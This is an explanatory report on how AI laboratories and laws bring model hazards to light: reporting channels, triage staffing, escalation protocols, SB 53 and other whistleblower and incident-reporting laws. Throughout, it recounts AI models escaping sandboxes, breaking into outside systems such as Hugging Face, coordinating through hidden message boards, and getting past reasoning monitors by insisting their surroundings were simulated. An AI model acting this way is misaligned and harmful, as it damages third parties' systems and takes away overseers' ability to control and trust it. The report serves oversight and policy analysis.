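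Hospital administrators said that staff had not thought of about six in ten of all the events as something to report. About another quarter were of a kind that staff usually reported but this time had not. Most of the missing reports were therefore lost at the second step, recognising a hazard, and stronger protection for reporters would not have recovered them. The inspector general recommended giving hospitals a list of events that staff should report.

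Staff may regard some of these events, such as bedsores and heavy bleeding after surgery, as an unfortunate part of hospital care. AI testers could similarly come to accept a model probing its sandbox as part of testing. The 14 percent figure comes from patients treated in American hospitals in 2008 and can't be applied to AI laboratories. But it shows that an organisation can have a working reporting channel and still not know about most of its problems.

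In a 1996 study of drug errors in eight units at two hospitals, the management researcher Amy Edmondson found that units with good leadership and teamwork had higher recorded error rates. She had expected them to have fewer errors. The recorded rate varied about tenfold across the units.

Edmondson suspected that the better-led units were more willing to discuss errors, not more likely to make them. She sent a researcher who knew neither the error rates nor her hypothesis to observe the units. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by recorded errors. In the least open units, nurses said they feared blame. With only eight units, the study can't rule out other explanations, such as differences between their patients, but it is still a good reason not to rank teams by how few problems they report.

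### Why can a rising count be good news?

The number of reports depends on how many hazards there are and what share of them people report. Suppose a laboratory has 100 sandbox escapes one year and staff report 10 percent of them, which gives 10 reports. The next year it improves the sandboxes and makes reporting easier, so there are only 60 escapes and staff report 40 percent of them, which gives 24 reports. The number of reports has more than doubled even though there were fewer escapes. A manager with a target of fewer reports would see this as a failure, and could most easily hit the target by discouraging reporting.

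A rising count of reports can also mean that safety is getting worse. To tell the difference, a company needs a second source of data that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. The hospital investigators used medical records. A laboratory can look for hazards in the records of what its models did, then check how many of those hazards its staff had already reported.

Anthropic has shown that such a search is feasible on a very large scale. After its July search missed an incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which the company used Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Anthropic was only looking for break-ins, but a laboratory could compare the results of a search like this with its internal reports to measure how often staff report such incidents.

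### A triage example

Someone has to sort through the reports that a good system attracts. Of the 500 reports a hypothetical laboratory receives each month, 5 describe serious hazards. The first reader flags 80 percent of the serious reports and 10 percent of the other 495. That reader therefore catches 4 serious hazards, misses 1, and raises about 50 false alarms.

In this example, only about one in 13 flagged reports describes a serious hazard. Serious hazards are so rare that even a first reader who seldom makes mistakes will flag many more false alarms than real hazards. After seeing so many false alarms, investigators may start to expect the next report to be one too.

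If a proper investigation takes six hours and a full-time investigator works 160 hours a month, the laboratory needs two investigators. A more cautious reader might catch 95 percent of the serious reports but wrongly flag 30 percent of the rest.

| Invented monthly figures | First reader | More cautious reader |
|---|---|---|
| Serious hazards flagged | 4 | 4.75 |
| Serious hazards missed | 1 | 0.25 |
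| False alarms | About 50 | About 149 |
| Investigators needed | 2 | About 6 |

Every four months, the cautious reader catches three serious hazards that would otherwise be missed, but the laboratory has to triple its team of investigators. Whether that is worth it depends on how much damage a missed hazard could do.

Adding caution without adding staff achieves little. If the laboratory has the original reader and only one investigator, the investigator can examine about half of the flagged reports that month and will reach, on average, 2 of the 5 serious hazards. The queue will grow by about 27 reports, and staff whose reports are waiting will reasonably conclude that nobody is reading them.

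The laboratory could also recheck a random tenth of the reports that its first reader rejected, about 45 a month. This has only a 10 percent chance of finding the missed hazard in any given month. Over a year, the chance of finding at least one is about 72 percent (1 − 0.9¹²), and finding one would show the laboratory that its screening was missing serious hazards.

Software can do some of the screening, as it did in Anthropic's search, but it can fail in ways a human reader might not. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, the monitors missed the company's most worrying incident, in which a model uploaded malicious software to a public code repository. The model had insisted that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this claim as true. In Anthropic's tests, its live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught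 this kind of behaviour.

Monthly averages also don't show whether urgent reports are read in time. OpenAI's responders had to decide on June 27 whether to let a test continue, and even a well-staffed team would have been too late if it had read the report the following week. A laboratory needs people on call who can recognise an urgent warning at night, as well as enough people to handle the other reports.

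### OpenAI's escalation plan

In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set out a new protocol for handling misbehaviour by its models. Each of the protocol's four parts corresponds to a weakness in what happened between May and July.

| Part of the plan | What it would settle | What went wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers | Which behaviours staff must escalate, such as attempts to get past a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents | A team saw both in late May, but security leaders did not hear about the message board |
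| Escalation protocol | How a warning from a monitor or an employee gets assessed and passed on | Responders identified the message board in June, but leaders still did not know about it in July |
| Response ownership | Which teams must take part in a response | Research and security staff each saw part of the problem |
| Decision rights | Who may pause or end a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart | On-call staff "advised" that the June test could continue, and testing resumed two days after the July takeover came to light |

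The triggers would have been especially useful in May. Like the hospitals' list of reportable events, they would help staff recognise that a behaviour matters even if it looks like routine cheating by a model.

OpenAI wrote most of the protocol in the future tense, saying that it "is developing" the triggers and "will identify" the teams. The protocol adds to an existing plan. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already described an incident response plan with procedures for judging severity and notifying the right teams, and listed employees as one source of warnings. Having this written procedure did not get the warning to the security leaders. Staff may not have known about the plan, or may not have thought that it applied to agents leaving each other notes.

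OpenAI says it has extended the automated monitors that read models' reasoning to training runs and evaluations of its most advanced models. It has also connected them to a system that aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone who can end the experiment, at any hour. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

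This default reverses the burden of proof that the engineers faced on the night before the Challenger launch. Under a similar rule on June 27, responders would have had to show that the alert was harmless before letting the test continue. They might still have dismissed the alert as normal behaviour for a hacking test, but if they were unsure, they would have had to stop the test.

The 30-minute rule applies to alerts from monitors, and OpenAI has not described an equivalent for employees who notice something the monitors missed. The people who saw the message board in May would have been in that position.

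### Has OpenAI carried out the plan?

On September 16, OpenAI announced a separate system for employees to flag misbehaviour by its models, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can use it and can ask the company to make a case public, ITPro reports. According to The Indian Express, senior safety and alignment leaders receive the reports and decide whether to investigate further.

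The new system gives staff a clear place to report a strange observation, which the May team may have lacked. But it deals mainly with what OpenAI tells the public. OpenAI has published deadlines for going public but none for deciding whether to stop a test. According to accounts of the system, reports go to safety and alignment leaders, although in May the security leaders needed to know. OpenAI may have another rule that sends urgent reports to the security leaders, but it hasn't described one.

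OpenAI published six reports with the framework, including one about models that used a software repository as a message board. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* notes that the earliest case dated from October 2025, about eleven months before the reports were published. The article also says that OpenAI officials had known about its agents' posts on the German wiki, and that the company gave as its reason for not disclosing them that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The new framework should close this kind of gap between categories. The reports show that OpenAI can now publish such cases, but it chose the six itself, and they don't show whether staff flagged them or whether anyone acted sooner as a result.

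OpenAI does not appear to have published the severity triggers or said who now holds each decision right. It has paused some training since August, so somebody has used the power to stop work. To judge the plan, an outsider would need to know, among other things, how long the first sighting took to reach someone who could pause the run. OpenAI could measure this in a drill by planting a fake message board and seeing who calls whom.

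### OpenAI's channel for raising concerns

Under OpenAI's January 2026 policy, employees and contractors can take a safety concern to the compliance team at any time, including when they think it isn't being addressed elsewhere. They can do so openly or through an anonymous "Integrity Line" that lets the team reply without learning who they are. The team consults experts and can pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a committee of the board.

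OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) referred concerns about research plans and launches to the teams responsible for them, so an employee could end up complaining to the people they were worried about. The 2026 version improves on this by giving safety concerns their own category and employees a way to bypass a manager who has ignored those concerns.

In this process, however, the compliance team only determines whether the "right decision makers" are deciding with enough information, and it can close a case after finding that they are. The two employees who emailed OpenAI executives about poor monitoring had already reached people with authority. If they had used this process, the compliance team could have found that the executives knew about the problem and had made their choice. The process therefore helps less when leaders have heard a warning and put the schedule first than when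 they haven't heard it.

OpenAI's policy is also vaguer about deadlines for safety concerns than for misconduct. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, credited OpenAI with introducing "concrete procedural timelines", including an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days, but those targets appear in the part of the policy about misconduct. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review ends, but it doesn't say how long the review may take.

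According to a footnote, contractors should report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The employer then tells OpenAI "as appropriate". That may be sensible for a dispute between two contractors, but it would be risky for a breach of safety rules at a testing firm, because the firm might lose OpenAI as a customer by passing the report on.

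### Anthropic, Microsoft and the scoring of safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety commitments of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, one of which was "speak-up culture". On that criterion, Anthropic and G42, which is based in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90 percent, Microsoft and xAI 75 percent, and OpenAI 25 percent. Most of the others scored 10 percent or less.

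Anthropic earned its score by letting staff anonymously tell the executive in charge of its safety policy about possible breaches of that policy. It promised to protect them from retaliation, to provide a route to the board for complaints about that executive, and not to impose non-disparagement agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. These measures address the fear of reporting, but the channel is for breaches of the policy. A tester who finds a danger that the policy's writers didn't foresee may not be sure whether to report it there.

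Microsoft directs concerns about its framework to the company's existing reporting channels, which offer anonymity and protection from retaliation. Staff may already know these channels, and people who don't specialise in AI can use them. But because the channels are general, the people who handle reports may be slow to recognise a technical hazard. On paper, Microsoft has been clearer about who hears a concern than about what that person must do next. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75 percent for naming risk owners, the highest score on that criterion, but 10 percent or less for its escalation procedures.

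The companies scored worse on their wider "risk culture", which includes training, drills and attention to early warning signs. Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or less. The chip-maker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 percent, for commitments that included regular safety drills and interviews with its engineers to pick up early signs of risk. Interviews are promising because they don't rely on an engineer deciding that something is worth reporting.

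These scores are based on published frameworks and don't measure whether staff report hazards. The researchers acknowledge that a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents. OpenAI scored 25 percent partly because its framework did not promise to protect reporters from retaliation, but the separate policy of January 2026 makes that promise. Campos and colleagues created the benchmark, and some of them also worked on the scoring, which involves judgement.

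Anthropic scored highly, yet its models broke into real systems for months without the company noticing. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have noticed the break-ins, so there was nothing to report, and the case doesn't prove that the channel failed. It does show that even a good channel can't reveal hazards that staff haven't noticed. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft appears to have published figures on how many hazards staff report through these channels or what the companies do about them.

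### Paying people to document hazards

At least one company has tried to offset the drawbacks of speaking up with bonuses. One person told Martelaro and colleagues that a former employer invited staff to write papers on possible failures, and paid a bonus to any employee who had described a failure that later happened.

The scheme gives people a reason to write down a worry before anyone can prove it, and it leaves a dated record that managers would find hard to deny. Oddly, though, it pays employees only if the company ignores their warning or its repair doesn't work, so an employee whose warning prevents the failure gets nothing. A company could instead pay for reports that lead to a repair or reveal something investigators didn't know.

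Any such payment would also attract weaker reports. If rewards doubled the number of harmless reports in the triage example without adding any serious ones, false alarms would rise from about 50 to about 99 a month, and the laboratory would need almost twice as many investigators.

There is no evidence on whether the bonus scheme brought more hazards to light. Martelaro and colleagues interviewed only eight people, and just one described the scheme. The interviews also revealed a stronger incentive not to find hazards. Some organisations had discouraged people from looking for them so that nobody could later blame the organisation for knowing. A small bonus is unlikely to persuade staff whose managers would prefer not to know.

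### Outside reviewers who can talk to staff

An outside reviewer can hear about hazards that staff are afraid to report or that managers have played down, if staff know they are allowed to talk. Tomek Korbak attributes his firing from OpenAI to how he communicated with METR. Whether or not he is right, his firing gives other OpenAI employees good reason to want written permission before they speak to a reviewer.

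Anthropic has allowed its staff to talk to METR and share confidential information for METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents. METR can also read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. This arrangement addresses employees' fear of breaking a confidentiality agreement and lets METR compare what they say with the records. It doesn't remove their fear of annoying a manager, unless METR can keep its sources' names from the company.

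The arrangement had one useful effect before METR published any findings. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the July search had missed. It contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January, three months before the earliest of the others. Staff found it without anyone having to blow the whistle, because they had to assemble complete records for someone else to read.

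Access is less useful if the company can hold back what the reviewer finds. Campos and colleagues recommend that developers commit not to interfere with or suppress the findings of outside organisations. Stelling and colleagues looked for that commitment in the twelve companies' frameworks, and every company scored zero. A company might still let a reviewer publish freely under a separate contract, but staff deciding whether to talk to the reviewer would need to know that.

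METR could test whether interviews reveal hazards that internal channels miss by counting how many of the hazards staff describe were already known to the company's leaders. If leaders knew about nearly all of them, the internal channels would be working better than recent events suggest. If they knew about few, the reviewers could trace the warnings that never reached leaders and find out where each one stopped.

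## Do whistleblower and incident-reporting laws bring out what companies keep inside?

A company can rewrite or ignore its own reporting policy, so legislators have tried to expose hazards through legislation. Whistleblower laws protect people who report, mainly by forbidding employers to punish them, but someone still has to decide to report. Incident-reporting laws require companies to tell a public authority about events that meet a legal definition, which helps only if the company knows about them. Neither kind of law necessarily covers a hazard that has not harmed anyone.

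### What does California's SB 53 protect and require?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, combines whistleblower protection with a duty to report (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Some of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year.

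The protection covers an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That includes a member of a safety evaluation team, but may not include an engineer who trains models and happens to see an agent escape. The law also doesn't mention contractors.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's rules. Violations include misleading the public about catastrophic risks and departing from the safety framework that a large developer must publish.

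A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do the damage in one of the ways the law lists:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
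- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not list journalists, rival laboratories, outside evaluators such as METR, or the owners of systems that a model has entered.

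An employee who sues has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have punished the employee anyway. This helps the employee when the company gives a different reason for a dismissal and keeps the details private.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Each month, the company must update the person who made a report on the investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. The monthly updates could ease employees' fear that nobody is listening, and the quarterly sharing gives warnings a way to reach senior leaders without managers softening them. But the law sets no deadline for finishing an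 investigation.

The duty on companies covers "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

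Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report. The 24-hour rule would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages, because a user's violent messages are not one of the four kinds of incident.

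### A contractor finds a hole in the sandbox

Suppose a tester at an outside firm notices that a lab's unreleased model can reach the internet when it shouldn't. The model has fetched one public web page and harmed nobody.

SB 53 almost certainly doesn't protect this tester. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against covered employees, but the tester works for a different company, which has never trained a frontier model. California law treats some people called contractors as employees, but someone on another firm's payroll usually isn't the laboratory's employee. The tester also has no right to use the laboratory's anonymous reporting channel.

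A member of the laboratory's own safety team would be covered, but would still have to connect the open network to a catastrophe. That connection might be reasonable if the model is very good at hacking, but it would be hard to make for someone who has seen only one line in a log.

The tester may have some protection under an older law. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees of any company who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, and SB 53 leaves it in place. A bad network setting isn't illegal in itself, but a large developer must follow its published framework. If that framework commits the developer to running such tests offline, the open connection could be a breach, and the tester could then safely report it to a government agency or a manager at the testing firm. If the framework, which the tester may never have read, doesn't cover test networks,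 the older law probably doesn't help. Neither law stops the laboratory from hiring a different testing firm next time.

The laboratory doesn't have to report the fault to the state. Nobody has died, and a model that uses an open connection hasn't deceived anyone, so the 15-day reporting period never begins. The tester could use the state's public reporting form, but would have to explain why the event is a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

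It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the July break-in, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face with no human directing them. No one died, and no published account puts the damage anywhere near $1 billion, so only the law's deception clause could have applied. Whether it did depends on whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI or merely doing things that OpenAI failed to notice. Even if the clause applied, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to tell the state, not Hugging Face.

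### Did California narrow the law too far?

Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* argues that SB 53 fails to protect most people who work at AI companies and leaves out dangers below the catastrophic threshold. The article overstates the law's effect when it credits it with ending confidentiality agreements that bar staff from speaking publicly, because the law only cancels terms that block reports to the recipients it lists. Khalid (2026), in *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short*, reports that internet freedom advocates consider the law too watered down to protect whistleblowers effectively.

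Earlier proposals were broader. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have expressly protected contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the most serious risks. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 describes yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The final law doesn't require these audits, only that large developers describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

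The law's defenders can answer that a broader bill had already failed. In September 2025, a California Assembly analysis listed the trade group TechNet as still opposed to SB 53 unless it was amended, though it cautioned that some groups might not have caught up with the latest changes. Legislators wrote in the law that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier and that further legislation might be needed later. Defenders can also argue that SB 53 turns a large developer's published promises into legal duties, so Section 1102.5 can protect any employee who reports a broken promise, not just members of the safety team.

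That is a good answer for employees who see a company break its framework. It doesn't help with dangers that the framework's writers never considered, and new models produce many of them. It also doesn't explain why the law leaves out contractors, who run some of the riskiest tests. Including them would have put few new demands on small companies, since SB 53 applies only to frontier developers.

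### How do other laws compare?

| Law | Who gets protection | What they can report | What companies must report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 87, with the whistleblower directive | Current and former staff, job applicants, contractors and suppliers | Breaches of the AI Act | Nothing under Article 87; other articles cover serious incidents | Applies since August 2, 2026 |
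| New York's RAISE Act | Staff rely on the state's general labour law | Under that law, lawbreaking or a substantial and specific public danger | Incidents of critical harm, within 72 hours of discovery | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, badly handled dangers, and security lapses that could let others obtain advanced AI | Nothing | Pending |

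Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. According to Digital Magazin, a German trade publication, companies with at least 50 staff must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If a company dismisses someone who reported, it has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. The directive also protects some people who go public as a last resort. It covers the firm a whistleblower works for too, and the retaliation it prohibits includes what a testing firm would fear, the early cancellation of a contract.

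The sandbox tester would still have to show reasonable grounds to believe that someone had broken the AI Act. The Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear whether a fault in a pre-release test would count as a breach. The EU's AI Office opened its own confidential reporting tool in November 2025, but Digital Magazin found no reliable data on how many reports it had received.

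New York may give the tester more protection. Its labour law has covered independent contractors as well as employees since 2022, and the danger they report doesn't have to be illegal or catastrophic. The state's RAISE Act, now signed, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents (summarised by the law firm Orrick, 2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also required reports of some events that had harmed nobody, such as a critical failure of technical controls that showed an increased risk of critical harm. The governor's later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

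In September 2026, without waiting for the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked workers who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure website. According to an article on Mondaq, which publishes commentary by law firms, she could already act under laws on data security and hacking. The article also advises companies to check that staff have a meaningful way to raise concerns internally. A public call for tips could therefore improve internal reporting even at companies that nobody complains about.

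The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover far more people and dangers than SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues prefer its test of a "substantial and specific" danger because federal whistleblower law has used those words for decades, and courts have not read them as requiring a catastrophe. The original bill already covers contractors, though Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with adding them. Someone who wins a case could get their job back and double their lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

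The bill may not protect early warnings. It protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, and a company has not yet failed to respond to a fault it hasn't heard about. A court might read that phrase broadly, and a separate clause protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. The bill also protects internal reports only when they go to someone at the whistleblower's own employer, so a tester at an outside firm could be protected for warning a manager there but might not be for emailing the laboratory directly.

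In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). On December 1, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill's contents. If neither the original bill nor the amendment passes before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start again in the next one.

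Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could replace the state laws. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that it would require developers to report safety incidents and would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that in November one of the bill's two authors was reworking it to override only weaker state laws and to expand incident reporting.

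Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) sets out the questions in a consultation that closes on January 8, 2027, including whether the listed types of wrongdoing cover AI risks. The list already includes danger to anyone's health or safety, so some AI hazards should qualify. However, a worker who goes to a regulator must reasonably believe that the information is "substantially true". This may worry someone who is unsure about a hazard, but it should be less of a concern if they report what they saw (the machine was online) rather than what they fear might follow. The government is also considering requiring private employers with 50 or more staff to have proper procedures for handling reports.

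### Do protection and money increase reporting?

There is little evidence on the AI laws. California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services don't have to publish their first anonymised summaries until January 2027. Economists have studied older laws, mostly those against fraud, in more detail.

In a 2010 article, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, 7 percent. In 82 percent of the cases where the employee's name became public, the employee said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties as a result.

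The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection for whistleblowing staff at listed companies. Dyck and colleagues found no rise afterwards in the share of exposed frauds that employees brought to light, although their data covered only about two years under the new law.

Financial rewards seemed to make more difference. Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues a company for defrauding the US government can keep part of what the government recovers. These rewards matter most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so the gap isn't all due to the rewards.

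Later studies come closer to isolating the effect of money. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied court rulings that made False Claims Act lawsuits more attractive in some parts of the United States. Whistleblowers there filed more lawsuits, and a larger share ended in settlements, which suggests that the money didn't only attract hopeless claims. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) studied the SEC's award programme, which began after the financial crisis. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what the regulator collects when penalties exceed $1 million. They estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent at newly exposed firms, relative to firms already covered by similar state laws.

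Raw totals of tips and money recovered are less informative. The SEC received about 3,000 tips in the programme's first full year and almost 25,000 in the year to September 2024, but two people sent more than 14,000 of the later tips. In *Grassley Celebrates National Whistleblower Appreciation Day* (2026), Sen. Chuck Grassley's office credits the False Claims Act with recovering about $85 billion since he strengthened it in 1986. Nobody can tell from that figure how much the government would have recovered without paying whistleblowers.

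Reducing what people stand to lose can also increase reporting. In another 2021 study, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers made more complaints to the US workplace safety regulator after their states raised unemployment benefits. This is probably the most relevant of these results, because the workers were reporting physical dangers rather than fraud. It also suggests that a payment on dismissal may reassure people more than the right to sue and perhaps win years later. But unemployment benefits would matter little to an AI researcher who might lose shares worth millions.

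### Why is a technical hazard harder to report than fraud?

Fraud has usually already happened by the time an employee reports it, and somebody knows they committed it. An employee with copies of the false invoices can show them to a regulator, and a court can eventually decide whether the accusation is true. But an employee who thinks a sandbox may not contain a model is making a claim about the future. If nothing goes wrong, that doesn't show whether the warning was mistaken or the laboratory was lucky. The company's managers may also sincerely believe the test is safe.

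Rewards based on penalties work badly for this kind of warning. There is no fine to share if the fault is legal or the company fixes it promptly. Even the largest SB 53 penalty for a single violation, $1 million, wouldn't exceed the SEC programme's threshold for an award. If the state still paid the whistleblower 30 percent, that would be $300,000, far less than Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI.

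Such a reward could also encourage employees to delay reporting, since they would earn more from a fault that became a breach of the law than from one the company fixed as soon as it heard about it. A regulator could instead pay fixed amounts for reports of serious hazards it didn't know about. But someone would have to judge, without a court verdict to rely on, whether a hazard was serious.

Many safety researchers would probably report without being paid. In a 2010 study of how people respond to different legal incentives, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel found that rewards could be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people already thought the conduct was morally wrong. For these researchers, protection and someone to report to who understands the hazard probably matter more than money.

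### Does a duty to report what you discover reward not looking?

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after it "discovers" one, but a company that never looks may never discover any. Patent law has the same problem. American courts can triple the damages when a company knowingly infringes a patent, and the legal scholar Mark Lemley wrote in 2008 that companies respond by telling their engineers not to read other companies' patents.

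A laboratory's old records might contain an incident it would have to report. A search would find the incident, and reporting it would cost the laboratory $20 million in legal and commercial damage. If the laboratory doesn't search, there is a 20 percent chance that an outsider reveals the incident anyway, which would cost it $50 million. The expected cost of not searching is $10 million (0.2 × 50), half the cost of searching and reporting. These figures are invented and leave out any gain from fixing the fault.

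That gain can be large. Laboratories need to know whether their models can escape, since an escaped model may attack the laboratory's own systems. They sometimes search without a legal deadline, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure. So the objection doesn't show that a duty to report makes companies stop looking altogether. It is stronger for searches that mainly protect outsiders, such as rereading months of old test records to check whether a model entered somebody else's computers.

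SB 53 also doesn't say whether a company discovers an incident when an engineer sees it, when a manager understands it, or when the legal department agrees that it is one. These can happen weeks apart. By OpenAI's account, its security leaders still didn't know in July about the message board that one team had seen in May. If discovery requires the legal department's agreement, a company can delay its reporting deadline by escalating slowly.

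American product safety rules deal with this more carefully. A manufacturer generally has 24 hours to report a dangerous defect, and the regulator treats it as knowing what it would have learned by taking due care over complaints and other information it received. The rules also allow five days, in ordinary circumstances, for an employee's information to reach the chief executive or whoever is responsible for reporting. After that, the regulator assumes it has arrived. Under a similar rule for AI, a company couldn't use a warning lost between two teams as an excuse. The New York legislature's June 2025 bill moved partway towards this by also starting the 72-hour reporting period when a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

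### Do legal risks make people write less down?

Staff may also avoid creating records that could hurt the company in court. At General Motors, Anton Valukas found that some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want them to, though he couldn't find a lawyer who had given that instruction. The company had also trained staff to choose their words carefully, for example by writing that a part "does not perform to design" instead of calling it defective. An engineer who follows that advice softens a warning before it reaches any manager.

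The habit extends beyond car makers. In 2024 a US judge ruling on Google's search monopoly criticised how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. That case was about competition, not safety, but chat settings and training that limit written records can also apply to engineers discussing a failed test.

No study seems to have measured whether reporting laws make AI staff write less, and they could make staff write more. An employee who might later need to prove retaliation has good reason to put a warning in writing, and a manager who might have to show that they acted on it has good reason to record what they did. The larger risk is probably that companies move discussions of hazards to phone calls or route them through lawyers, whose advice courts usually can't see. Investigators would then struggle to work out who knew what.

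### Safe harbours and duties to monitor

A safe harbour reduces the legal penalty for a company that reports a violation, much as immunity does for individual American pilots. The US Environmental Protection Agency has had one since 1995. If a company finds a violation through a systematic audit, tells the agency within 21 days and corrects it promptly, the agency can waive the punitive part of the fine. Companies that meet the other conditions but find the violation some other way get a 75 percent reduction, so companies have a reason to audit. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found in 2011 that facilities that reported their own violations later complied better and had fewer accidental toxic releases, though these facilities may have been more conscientious to begin with.

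The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies in the United States some protection from liability when they share information about cyber threats. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that business groups cite this protection as an incentive to share. Congress has so far extended the law only to December 11, 2026. The law may cover the address of a server that an agent attacked, but it's less likely to cover a general warning that a model tends to reason its way to the false conclusion that real targets are simulated.

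SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests but gives the company no immunity for what it reports. A full amnesty would go too far, because a company could escape responsibility for a reckless test by reporting it. The environmental policy avoids this by excluding repeat violations and those that cause serious actual harm. An AI version could also protect only companies that promptly warn the outsiders affected.

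Since 2005, American law has let hospitals send analyses of medical errors to registered patient safety organisations, and patients who sue generally can't use those analyses in court. Patients can still get their medical records, so the hospital can't use this protection to hide what happened to them. A similar law could keep an AI laboratory's logs open to investigators while protecting its engineers' candid discussion of what went wrong.

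A duty to monitor more directly addresses the incentive not to look. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow that description. But the developer chooses what to promise, so a company that wants to find few incidents can commit to little monitoring. Legislators could require companies to monitor every test that involves a dangerous capability and to keep the records long enough for someone else to check them.

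In the invented example, a duty to monitor would change the laboratory's choice only if it added a penalty of more than $50 million for not looking, because the laboratory would have a one in five chance of paying it. That is 50 times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. A safe harbour would also change the choice if it cut the cost of reporting below $10 million. Any measure that raised the chance of exposure above 40 percent, such as protecting a contractor who has seen the logs, would change it too.
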